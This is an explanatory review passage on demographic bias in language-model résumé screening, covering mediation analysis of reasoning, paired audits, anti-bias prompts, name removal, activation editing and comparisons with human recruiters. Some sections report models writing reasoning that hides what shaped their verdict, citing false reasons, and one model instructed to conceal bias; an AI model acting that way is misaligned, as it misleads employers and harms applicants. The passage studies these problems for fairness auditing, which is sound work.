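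One of the sentences that helped candidates most was a reminder that "the question is whether he should be interviewed". It raised the chance of an interview by 1.2 to 7.5 points, probably because an interview requires less than a job offer. No employer would see bias in the sentence itself, but the researchers' tables show that for seven of the eight résumés, it appeared more often with a Black woman's name than with a White man's.

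Across all the sentence groups, those that helped a candidate tended to appear more often for the Black woman. The correlation was only 0.25, so a sentence's effect accounts for about 6% of the variation in how much its frequency differed between the two names. Still, the direction matches the gap Karvonen and Marks found in decisions.

### What the 77.5% means

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, which splits a total effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, here the model's choice of sentences, and the part that does not. An invented example with a single sentence, "The experience is relevant", shows the calculation.

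| | White man's name | Black woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning texts with the sentence | 45% | 60% |
| Interview rate with the sentence | 60% | 62% |
| Interview rate without it | 20% | 22% |
| Overall interview rate | 38% | 46% |

The total gap is 8 percentage points. The sentence raises the interview rate by 40 points under either name and appears 15 points more often for the Black woman. Sentence choice therefore contributes 0.15 × 40 = 6 points, which means it mediates 6 / 8 = 75% of the gap. The remaining 2 points are the direct effect, the difference between the names when the text is the same.

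With many groups of sentences, the calculation adds up their contributions:

$$\text{total gap} = \text{direct effect} + \sum_i (\text{difference in frequency})_i \times (\text{effect on decision})_i$$

Macar and colleagues estimated this with a regression for each résumé, comparing only the Black woman's and White man's names. On average, the choice of sentences accounted for 77.5% of the gap between the two names. This suggests that the text route matters more than the direct route in this model, but the estimate is less reliable than it appears.

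The regression uses ordinary associations between sentences and decisions, not the effects measured by continuing the text, so it can produce the error that the continuations were designed to avoid. Suppose that a name affects the decision directly, without changing what the model writes about the résumé, and the model then writes "Therefore, the answer is no" before its verdict. If the regression includes that sentence as one of its groups, the sentence will appear to mediate nearly the whole gap, although it only states the decision. The regression also records only whether each kind of sentence appeared, not its wording or position, which could make the estimated share of the gap that the sentences mediate too low.

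Some of the results behind the average are also uncertain. Mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés, and a percentage share becomes erratic when the total gap is small. Because the comparison changed race and gender together, it cannot separate their effects. The researchers chose résumés on which the model was undecided, where a small influence is most likely to matter, and they tested one small model on one kind of job. A larger model might do more of its evaluation before writing anything, which could allow a larger direct effect.

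Another experiment in the same work gives better causal evidence, though not about résumés. The researchers gave a different model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and picked 40 reasoning texts that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then pasted the opening sentences of each text into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they pasted, the more often the model reached the hinted answer, which shows that the text itself carried the hint's influence. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence.

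Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", a real but biased process in which hidden information influences many small choices. Karvonen and Marks lean towards thinking that a model screening résumés can easily produce plausible reasons after the fact. A researcher could help decide between these accounts for hiring by pasting reasoning written under one name under the other and checking whether the verdict depends on the text or the name. Macar and colleagues did not try this with résumés.

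### Name effects without a group gap

Changes in the text can also affect applicants without favouring any group overall. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of 1,073 synthetic résumés, each under names from eight combinations of race and gender. Each summary reported facts in three sentences and explained in a fourth how well the applicant fitted the job. They also ran every version twice under the same name to separate the effect of a name from ordinary variation between runs.

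The factual content hardly changed, and the average tone differed between groups by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The evaluative wording did shift with the name, mostly in a few extreme cases. When a model made hiring judgments from these summaries, the shifts made its decisions less stable but did not consistently favour one group.

### Reading reasons and testing outcomes

Reading a model's reasons can still expose errors. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) reports that models choosing between equally qualified candidates sometimes cited "better formatting" when the résumés had similar formatting. An employer can catch this kind of error by comparing the résumés. But even if every stated reason is true, the model may still be biased, because it might have chosen different true reasons if the candidate had a different name.

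A paired audit is more reliable, because it works whether the name acts through the text or directly. Suppose an employer tests 800 résumés, each under a name from group A and a name from group B, and the decision changes for 100 of them, 65 in favour of group A and 35 in favour of group B. The callback gap is (65 − 35) / 800 = 3.75 percentage points. McNemar's test, which Karvonen and Marks and Arcuschin and colleagues both use, compares the two counts:

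$$z = \frac{65 - 35}{\sqrt{65 + 35}} = 3.0$$

By this test, the gap is statistically significant.

Detecting a small gap requires many résumés. Arcuschin and colleagues calculate that if changing the names changes a fifth of decisions, a test with 200 résumés has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 9 points, and a test with 1,600 has the same chance of detecting a gap of about 3 points. An employer with a few dozen applicants would have to add résumés from earlier vacancies or rely on someone else's audit.

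Arcuschin and colleagues also checked their method by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour certain applicants without revealing this in its reasoning. They detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases. They missed the other six because the software that checked the explanations wrongly classified those biases as disclosed.

An employer cannot learn from outcome tests why a gap arises, and the cause affects which remedy is likely to work. If names affect ratings mainly by changing what the model writes about, requiring it to assess the same evidence for every applicant could narrow the gap. This may not help if names affect ratings directly, because the model could write identical assessments of two applicants and still rate them differently.

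## Structured criteria, anti-bias instructions and hidden names

Employers who ask a model to reason before rating often change other parts of the prompt at the same time. They may set fixed criteria and a fixed scale, tell the model not to discriminate, or remove applicants' names. If the rating gap between groups then narrows, these other changes may account for all of the narrowing.

### Fixed criteria and scales

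Vaishampayan and colleagues guess that specific criteria leave less room for a name to affect the rating, which is plausible. A broad question about whether to hire someone doesn't specify what counts, so the model might treat a short career as promising for one applicant and as a weakness for another.

How much structured criteria reduce bias depends on which ratings the name affects. Suppose a name adds half a point to a model's overall rating. If the employer instead averages separate ratings for experience, skills, education and certifications, and the name adds half a point only to the skills rating, the advantage shrinks to 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 points. If the name adds half a point to all four ratings, the advantage is still half a point.

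A model may also weigh the same criteria differently for different groups. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) reports this for a model that scored freelancers. Demographic traits had no significant effect on average, but a lower daily rate, for example, raised European women's scores more than the reference group's.

Equal treatment on average can hide this. In an invented example, each year of experience adds 0.2 points to a man's score and 0.1 to a woman's, but every woman starts with an extra 0.5. They score the same with five years' experience, but the man is 0.5 points ahead with ten years and the woman is 0.4 ahead with one. An employer can prevent this by having the model rate each criterion separately and using ordinary software to combine the ratings with fixed weights, although the name could still affect the separate ratings.

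Even when every level of a rating scale is defined, the numbering and order of the levels can affect a model's ratings. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbering of rating scales but kept the written definition of each level. In all 35 combinations of model and task, the converted scores matched the originals no better than scores from a repeat run on the original scale, and often worse. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that listing the levels in a different order changed which text a model ranked first in 15% to 41% of prompts. Neither experiment involved demographic groups, but both suggest that an employer should use exactly the same scale for every applicant.

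To isolate the effect of structured criteria on a model's bias, an experiment would have the model rate the same résumés under swapped names, once with a broad question and once with fixed criteria, and change nothing else. No such experiment appears to have been published, so the effect is unknown.

Two studies come close to testing whether fixed criteria narrow group gaps. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025), general-purpose models rated résumés against fixed criteria such as relevant experience, and significant group gaps remained. There were no ratings under a broad question for comparison, so we can't tell whether the criteria had narrowed the gaps. Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, found smaller differences between groups when they presented the facts about a person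 as a formal bulleted list instead of prose. But this changed the presentation of the facts, not the criteria for judging them.

When Tan and colleagues reworded their scoring instruction, the average gap hardly changed, but it narrowed for some models and widened for others. Asking for identical scores for identical candidates reduced the difference between the best- and worst-treated groups from 8.5 to 7.4 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2 but raised it from 3.6 to 6.8 for Qwen3-8B.

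### Structured assessment by people

Education Next's *How to Reduce Racial Bias in Grading* describes an experiment in which teachers graded identical second-grade writing samples, presented as the work of either a Black or a White student. When teachers used a general grade-level scale, the White student had an advantage of 4.7 percentage points. The gap almost disappeared when they used a rubric with specific criteria. According to The Hechinger Report, about 1,500 teachers took part, and the gap came from the White teachers, who were 8 points less likely to rate the Black student's sample as being on grade level. Teachers of colour graded both versions about the same.

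Structure has also helped in hiring tasks. Wolgast, Bäckström and Björklund (2017), in *Tools for fairness*, asked students to select job applicants on a computer and gave some of the students tools for organising the information. These students chose more competent applicants and discriminated less by ethnicity. The effects were stronger when the researchers increased the students' motivation to follow the procedure.

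A 2025 systematic review, *Interventions to Reduce Implicit Bias in High-Stakes Professional Judgements*, reports that adding structure worked in seven of eight studies, six of which concerned hiring or shortlisting. In one, evaluators decided how much each criterion should count before they read any applications, which eliminated the gender preference that male raters typically showed. This tally doesn't measure the size of the benefit, and journals may be less likely to publish failures. Still, the evidence that structure helps human raters is much better than the evidence that it helps models.

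The human results may not carry over to models. People who commit to criterion weights in advance can't adjust them later to suit a favoured applicant. A model usually receives the criteria, the résumé and the name together and computes every rating from all of them. Applying fixed criterion weights outside the model would be closer to the human procedure.

### Instructions not to discriminate

Adding an anti-bias instruction to the prompt may make the candidate's name less influential, but the name is still part of the text from which the model computes its answer.

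The early results were encouraging. In 2023, Tamkin and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 2.0 yes/no questions about 70 decisions, such as whether to make a job offer or grant a visa. Varying the person's age, gender and race produced 9,450 questions. The researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to "yes" and compared each group with 60-year-old White men. In simplified form, their discrimination score is

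$$\text{score} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{group}}}{1 - p_{\text{group}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{baseline}}}{1 - p_{\text{baseline}}}$$

A score of 0 means no difference. If the baseline probability is 50%, a score of 1 corresponds to 73% for the other group.

Without an anti-bias instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not White, and it disfavoured people over 60. Either telling the model that discrimination was illegal or asking it to decide as if it had never seen the demographic details cut the average bias score to about 0.15, which would move a probability of 50% to about 54%. The new decisions correlated with the old ones at about 0.92, so the model had not simply started giving everybody the same answer. Neither instruction asked for reasoning, so the reductions in bias did not depend on it.

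The questions described each person in a paragraph instead of a résumé. The score also varied about as much with the style of the question as with the choice of instruction, so the benefit might not hold in a different prompt.

Karvonen and Marks tested this on real résumés with four instructions: a brief reminder that discrimination is illegal, a stronger legal warning from Tamkin and colleagues against favouring or disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups, a request to check for hidden assumptions, and a long statement on neutral hiring. The table gives the racial gap in percentage points when the models answered yes or no, with positive values favouring Black candidates.

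| Model | Simple prompt, average of four instructions | With Meta's description: legal reminder | Legal warning | Hidden assumptions | Neutrality statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 11.3 | 7.1 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 6.2 | 10.8 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 8.3 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
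| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 14.4 | 4.1 | 14.9 | 13.0 |

The four open models, like the other three, had small gaps with the simple prompt and mostly larger ones with the company description. No instruction worked best for every model. Mistral had its smallest gap with the legal warning, but Gemini had one of its largest. Some of this variation will be chance, since each figure comes from at most 240 pairs of decisions.

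An instruction that seems to work for race may fail for gender. With the legal reminder, GPT-4o had a racial gap of only 1.3 points but still favoured women by 7.9 points. Even in the simple prompt, it favoured women by 6.8 points when told to check for hidden assumptions.

Karvonen and Marks write that their anti-bias instructions reduced bias to near zero in the simple prompt, but their tables include no condition without an instruction, so the gaps with that prompt might have been small anyway. The more important finding for an employer is that large gaps can persist despite an instruction.

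Some anti-bias instructions may widen a gap. Gerszberg and colleagues prompted the older models they tested to uphold "company values of diversity, equity, and inclusion" by evaluating candidates fairly and without bias. In 11 of 13 comparisons of hiring decisions, the evidence of a gender difference became stronger. For GPT-3.5 with pronouns, the *p*-value fell from 0.26 to less than 10⁻⁸⁶. Both conditions used the same number of queries, so such a large fall almost certainly means that the gap grew. The mention of diversity may have led the models to favour women. The modified prompts worked somewhat better for pay, where the models tended to favour men, but not consistently.

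### A more specific instruction in Japan

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried a more explicit instruction on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o. They had Claude convert 60 real résumés from finance and healthcare, mostly written for American jobs, into the standard Japanese format. Each résumé appeared under 12 male and 12 female first names, all with the surname Sato. The models rated the finance applicants for jobs as finance managers and secretaries, and the healthcare applicants for jobs as doctors and nurses.

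The prompt was already structured, with ratings from 1 to 10 on job relevance, experience, fit with Japanese workplace culture and overall suitability, and an instruction to rely on specific information in the résumé. Applicants with female names still scored 0.162 points higher overall (95% confidence interval 0.121 to 0.203). The difference is small (Cohen's d of about 0.1), but it shows that structure had not eliminated the effect of the name.

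The models also had to give their scores before their reasons, so the name must have influenced the scores directly unless a model used built-in reasoning first.

The added instruction told the models to ignore the applicant's name and gender completely, not to infer gender from the name, and to judge only the skills, experience and achievements in the résumé. The gap fell from 0.162 to 0.137 points. In the main statistical model, the estimated reduction was 0.023 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.068 to an increase of 0.021. Hoffstedde and colleagues conclude that the instruction brought no meaningful reduction, but the interval is also consistent with a reduction of up to about two-fifths of the gap.

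The researchers do not explain why their main comparison uses 2,976 pairs of ratings when the design should have produced 7,200 without the instruction. They acknowledge that they tested only one wording of the instruction, so another might have worked better.

### Removing names

Hiding a name removes the signal instead of asking the model to ignore it. Hoffstedde and colleagues used software to replace every applicant's name with a placeholder. In the four models they could analyse, this reduced the 0.139-point gender gap by 0.135 points.

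The design guaranteed this result because removing the names made the male and female versions of each résumé identical, so any remaining difference in scores had to be random. About 17% of the identical pairs still received different scores, even at a temperature of zero. The experiment confirms that removing names eliminates name bias, but it can't show how much bias would remain in real résumés with other clues to gender.

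The fifth model, GPT-4o, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder. The researchers attribute this to a conflict with the model's safety filter. An employer who removes names should check for such refusals, because an applicant the model doesn't rate could be left out without anyone noticing.

Other details can reveal an applicant's group because they are more common in some groups than others. A language may reflect family background, a hobby may be more popular among men, and a college may have mostly Black students. A model learns such associations from its training text and can combine several weak clues into a confident guess.

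Given only an applicant's languages from the nameless Singapore résumés, Gemini 3 Flash identified the intended ethnicity with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of about 0.97. Without any of the added details, its score was 0.13. Languages did not reveal gender, for which the score was 0.47, but it rose to 0.77 when Tan and colleagues restored the activities, to 0.86 with volunteering and to 0.98 with hobbies. The researchers deliberately chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés may reveal less.

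Colleges can have a similar effect. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from their résumés and added membership in a college's alumni technology network. They used Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, to indicate Black applicants, and Georgetown and Emory to indicate White applicants. With Meta's description in the prompt, four open models favoured the applicants from historically Black colleges by an average of 2.3 to 7.6 points. The researchers acknowledge that a college may also signal prestige or region.

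An employer could remove these details as well, but some are relevant to the job. A customer service job may require Mandarin, and a degree is often a legitimate requirement. *Resumes vs. application forms* points out that applicants decide what to put in a résumé, and some include their marital status, number of dependents or photograph. A form that asks everyone only for job-related information would keep out many of these details. It would also give the model the same kind of evidence about each applicant, which fixed criteria alone cannot do.

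### Editing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to stop the model from using information about race and gender, wherever in the résumé it came from. Each layer of a model represents every token as a long list of numbers. Information about race or gender often corresponds to a particular direction in the space of these numbers, so the representations of texts about one group tend to lie further along that direction than those of texts about another.

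To find the directions, the researchers ran the models on the short descriptions of people from Tamkin and colleagues' experiment. They compared the average numbers for White and Black people, and for men and women. When the model later read a résumé, they moved its position along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups. For one direction, the calculation is

$$v' = v - (v \cdot u - b)\,u$$

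Here $v$ is the original list of numbers, $u$ is the direction, $v \cdot u$ is the text's position along it, and $b$ is the midpoint. If the groups' average positions are 2 and 6, the midpoint is 4, and a résumé at 5.5 moves to 4. Every résumé then has the same position, so the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. The researchers made this change to every token in every layer. They used the midpoint because setting the position to zero stopped the Gemma-3 models from giving valid answers.

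The next table gives the results with Meta's description, averaged over the four anti-bias instructions. A positive gap favours Black over White candidates, or female over male candidates. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Model | Racial gap before | Racial gap after | Gender gap before | Gender gap after | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
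| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 | −0.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.7 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 | −0.6 | 6.8 | 2.4 | −0.1 |

After editing, every average gap was below 2.5 points, including in the college experiment and in a test with General Motors' description and a selective hiring rule. The edit's success in the college experiment is also evidence that the models had responded to race there, because the researchers had found the racial direction using other texts.

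The averages can understate the remaining gaps, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. After editing, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under the hidden-assumptions instruction and men by 3.2 points under the neutrality statement. With about 220 pairs for each instruction, chance could explain much of this, but the low average does not guarantee a small gap under every prompt.

Editing also changed how strict some models were. With Meta's description, Gemma-3 12B accepted 54% of candidates before editing and 67% after it. Acceptance rose for both Black and White candidates, so closing the gap does not explain the increase. Greater leniency does not explain the narrower gap either, because by the same bell-curve calculation as before, it would have left a racial gap of about 9 points, and the actual gap was 0.2. An employer who edits a model would still need to check its cut-off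 and the quality of its decisions.

This method requires access to the model's internal calculations. Employers can use it on an open model they run themselves, but not on a Claude, GPT or Gemini model they access through an API.

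## How models compare with human recruiters

An employer who worries about a model's bias should compare that bias with the bias of the recruiters the model would replace. The student raters in the 2025 study are a poor substitute for recruiters because they were not hiring anyone. Field experiments give better evidence because the employers have real vacancies and don't know that anyone is testing them.

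### Field experiments on employers

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. Most employers received four, two with stronger qualifications and two with weaker ones. In each pair, the researchers randomly assigned one résumé a typically White name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a typically Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Employers called back 9.65% of the applicants with White names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a callback gap of 3.2 percentage points. A White name raised the callback rate about as much as eight extra years of experience.

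Most employers called none of the applicants. Of the 220 who called at least one, 111 favoured the White names, 46 favoured the Black names and 63 treated the two groups equally.

Stronger qualifications raised the callback rate by 2.3 percentage points for White names and 0.5 points for Black names. Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that employers reward quality more in White applicants. But the 1.8-point difference between the two increases has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain it.

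Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, ran a much larger experiment. They sent 83,643 applications for 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large companies. Each job usually received four pairs of applications, with one White and one Black name in each pair. Within 30 days, the companies contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names.

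The headline gap is 2.1 points. It is 1.96 points if every job counts equally and 1.87 if every company does, leaving out five that contacted almost nobody. Gao and colleagues quote a lower figure from this experiment, 1.6 points, which they describe as the gap within employers. That description seems inconsistent with the design, because nearly every job received applications with both kinds of name, so the 2.1 points already come from comparisons within the same employer. Kline and colleagues do report 1.6, but as one of their estimates of how much the gap varies between companies.

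The racial gap varied widely across companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, almost as much as the average gap. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Men and women heard back equally often on average, but some companies favoured men and others women, so the gender gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies.

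Software sometimes decides how an employer responds to an application. Of the 108 companies, 83 took applications through outside platforms, and such platforms often advertise automated screening. Kline and colleagues argue that the platforms explain little of the variation in racial gaps between companies, because average gaps differed only slightly between platforms. They put the platforms' share at 0.1%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Their standard deviations, about 0.6 points between platforms and 1.85 between companies, give (0.6 / 1.85)² ≈ 10%, which is still a small share.

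### The same test on 14 models

Gao and colleagues adapted this design for models. They took 6,006 real postings for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of candidates for each, identical except for the name. Each model acted as a hiring manager and answered only "yes" or "no" when asked whether a candidate should get a phone screen. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-5 family and never had models write reasons before answering, so the audit can't show whether reasoning would change the gaps.

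GPT-3.5 Turbo gave both candidates the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. Those pairs reveal nothing about which group it favoured. In the other 1,396, it accepted only the White-named candidate 953 times and only the Black-named candidate 443 times. The callback gap is therefore (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 points. McNemar's test, applied to these counts as before, gives

$$z = \frac{953 - 443}{\sqrt{953 + 443}} \approx 13.6$$

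Such a split would almost never occur by chance. The four pairs for each posting are not independent, but the result held when the researchers resampled whole postings.

The table gives the results for all 14 models. Positive gaps favour White or male names, and negative gaps favour Black or female names. Gaps in brackets are not statistically significant at the 5% level. The callback rates come from the race test.

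| Model | Callback rate | Racial gap (points) | Only White accepted | Only Black accepted | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 91% | 2.12 | 953 | 443 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 78% | (−0.14) | 871 | 904 | (0.11) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | (−0.16) | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | (−0.16) | 428 | 467 | −0.53 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | (−0.35) | 1,099 | 1,183 | −5.80 |
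| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 | 1,016 | (−0.03) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 | 881 | Not reported |
| GPT-4o mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 | −1.85 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 | 354 | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 | 571 | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 | 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 | 792 | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 | 895 | −0.67 |
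| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −0.84 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, is the only model that favoured White names and the only one that favoured men. Of the 13 models from 2024 onwards, nine significantly favoured Black names, and seven still did after correcting for the number of tests. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women.

Gao and colleagues call this a reversal between generations of models. The evidence on the later generation is good, but the evidence on the earlier one comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their finding that models which favour Black names tend to favour women also depends on that model. Across the 13 models with both results, the correlation between the racial and gender gaps is 0.31, but it falls to −0.07 when GPT-3.5 Turbo is excluded.

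GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 points is almost identical to the 2.1 points among large employers, but the model called back 91% of candidates and the employers 24%. The next table adds the ratio of the two groups' callback rates and the implied *d* from the earlier bell-curve calculation, which both take the overall callback rate into account. The models' rates for each group are approximate.

| Experiment | White names | Black names | Gap (points) | Black rate / White rate | Implied *d* |
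|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan, employers | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| Kline and colleagues, employers | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92% | 90% | 2.1 | 0.98 | 0.13 |
| Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 40.5% | 43.5% | −3.0 | 1.07 | −0.08 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo was fairer than the large employers by the ratio of callback rates, but its bias was about twice as large as theirs by implied *d*. The employers of 2001 and 2002 had the largest gap on every measure, although Llama 3.1 8B's gap in percentage points was nearly as large, in the opposite direction.

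The tasks also differed. The models saw only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, with no description of the work. Unlike a recruiter with one vacancy, they could accept as many candidates as they liked.

### A smaller gap, a reversed gap and equal treatment

Suppose a company's recruiters favour White applicants by 3 points. A model that favours White applicants by 1 point has a smaller gap, while a model that favours Black applicants by 3 points is as biased as the recruiters, but against different people. If the company split its vacancies equally between the recruiters and the second model, its overall figures would show no gap, even though every applicant had faced a biased decision.

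A model with no gap between groups may still treat individuals unequally. GPT-oss-120b had no significant racial gap, but it gave different answers to the two candidates in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5 Turbo. It accepted so few candidates that roughly 45% of its acceptances went to someone whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. Gemma 4 31B had a significant gap but gave different answers in only 547 pairs, so a change of name was less likely to coincide with a different outcome under Gemma than under GPT-oss-120b.

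Some of these reversals may be random, like the differing scores for identical résumés in the Japanese experiment. GPT-oss-120b's results need particular caution because the model called back 13% of candidates in the race test but 45% in the gender test. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

Large employers show no gender gap on average because some favor men and others favor women. A woman whom one company rejects unfairly may therefore do better at the next, but if all of them used the same model, she would face the same bias each time. Recruiters' racial gaps also vary widely between companies, so a company whose recruiters have almost no gap could widen it by switching to a model with a smaller gap than the national average.

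### Alignment training and hiring

After training a model on large amounts of text, developers train it further to follow instructions and respect human norms, a stage called alignment training. Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in alignment training caused the reversal, but they did not test this. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) tested it in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* by comparing ten pairs of models before and after alignment training.

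Their full audit covered 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates, whose résumés stated their gender, race and whether they had a disability. The candidates also differed in qualifications, so the researchers used a regression to separate the two influences. In simplified form, it is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{choose A})}{P(\text{choose B})} = \beta_{\text{trait}} \times (\text{difference in trait}) + \text{effect of qualifications}$$

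A β of zero means the trait has no effect. For women, the average β after alignment training was 0.123. Since e^0.123 is about 1.13, a model would choose a woman 13% more often than an equally qualified man, or in about 53 of 100 direct comparisons.

The researchers set these results beside a meta-analysis of 169 field experiments from several countries.

| Candidates | Compared with | Models after alignment training | Human employers |
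|---|---|---|---|
| Women | Men | 13% more often | 4% more often |
| Black | White | 9% more often | 32% less often |
| Disabled | Not disabled | 6% less often | 41% less often |

On these figures, alignment-trained models reverse the racial gap, widen the gap in favour of women and shrink the disability gap without removing it.

The contrast between models and humans on race depends heavily on the human benchmark. An analysis of 24 US experiments found a disadvantage of about 27% for Black applicants, while Kline and colleagues' study of large employers found about 9%. The models' preference for Black candidates is about as strong as those employers' preference for White candidates. For disability, a separate field experiment found a penalty of 26% rather than 41%.

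The two columns also measure different things. The human figures are ratios of callback rates, which change with an employer's selectivity. By the bell-curve calculation, the ratio of 0.68 (shown as 32% in the table) would rise to about 0.83 if an employer who called back 10% of White applicants began calling back half of them. The models instead had to choose one of two candidates every time. They were also told each candidate's race, whereas employers in field experiments usually infer it from a name.

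Within the ten matched pairs, alignment training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413%, and the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because candidates' qualifications and traits explained almost none of the models' choices before alignment training. The models had little bias at that stage because they picked nearly at random, which also made them useless for hiring.

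Alignment training also made the weight of every qualification 3.4 to 4.5 times as large. The advantage of women became about five times as large, so it grew by between 10% and 50% relative to qualifications. The disability penalty became only 2.5 times as large, so it shrank relative to qualifications. Wang and colleagues are right that alignment training gave demographic traits a larger effect on decisions, but much of this increase came from making the decisions less random.

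The models also gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills. When a résumé listed no work experience, and so no evidence of those skills, the models penalised all three groups more heavily. A demographic preference can therefore help a group's experienced applicants but hurt its beginners.

Disabled candidates gained least from their qualifications. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data is the cause. Of the safety examples used to train Olmo 3, an open model, 4.6% mention disability, 5.8% mention gender and 5.1% mention race. The difference is wider among examples that argue for a group's equality, where disability appears 40% less often than race. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by retraining the model with more balanced examples.

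### People and models given the same task

The fairest comparison would give recruiters and models identical résumés with randomly assigned names. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* explains how to run its freelancer-profile experiment with human recruiters, but it reports results only for a model.

*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares people and models directly using factorial surveys, in which respondents judge invented people whose traits vary independently. In the hiring task, the models were less likely to hire men than women. Llama and Mistral models were more likely to hire African Americans than White people, while Qwen models slightly favored White people. The human respondents showed no significant preference by gender or race.

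This makes the models look more biased than people, but survey respondents may answer more fairly than they would act as recruiters, because they know that researchers will read their answers and they aren't filling a real job. Field experiments avoid this problem, and they show that employers favour White names.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, studied biases that a decision-maker acquires while making decisions. They gave models a game that psychologists had already run with people. In each of 40 rounds, the player fills a job in an imaginary city by choosing among four applicants, one from each of the invented groups Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. The player then learns whether the hire succeeded. Every applicant has a 90% chance of success in every job, but the player doesn't know this.

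People tend to repeat what has worked. If a Tufa succeeds as a doctor, they hire more Tufas as doctors, and soon each group has its own kind of work. The researchers measured this with a stratification index. For each group, they calculated the entropy of its jobs, a measure of how evenly they were spread over four types, such as doctors and janitors. The index is the average shortfall from a perfectly even spread:

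$$SI = 2 - \text{average entropy of the groups' jobs}$$

It is 0 if every group is spread evenly over the four types of work, 1 if every group is split equally between two types, and 2 if each group does only one type.

| Decision-maker | Stratification index |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
| People | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B with chain-of-thought | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models tested | 1.39 |
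| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 without chain-of-thought | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above zero because 40 hires never divide perfectly evenly. Chain-of-thought prompting lowered the index in most leading models, but often not significantly. o3, which is trained to reason, had one of the highest scores. Newer and larger models separated the groups more than their predecessors did, even though they usually do better on standard questions about stereotypes. Making diversity an explicit part of the goal was the most effective remedy.

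The groups usually ended up in different jobs from one run to the next, so most of the pattern probably came from early successes within the game. Claude Sonnet 4 without chain-of-thought was more consistent between runs than the other models, which suggests that the groups' names or some other fixed feature also influenced it.

Every applicant had the same chance of success, so the models lost no points by hiring only Tufas as doctors, and the instructions did not require an even spread. The result is a warning about systems that learn from the outcomes of earlier hires, but it has little bearing on a model that rates each résumé separately and gets no feedback on how the person performed.

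### People who see a model's advice

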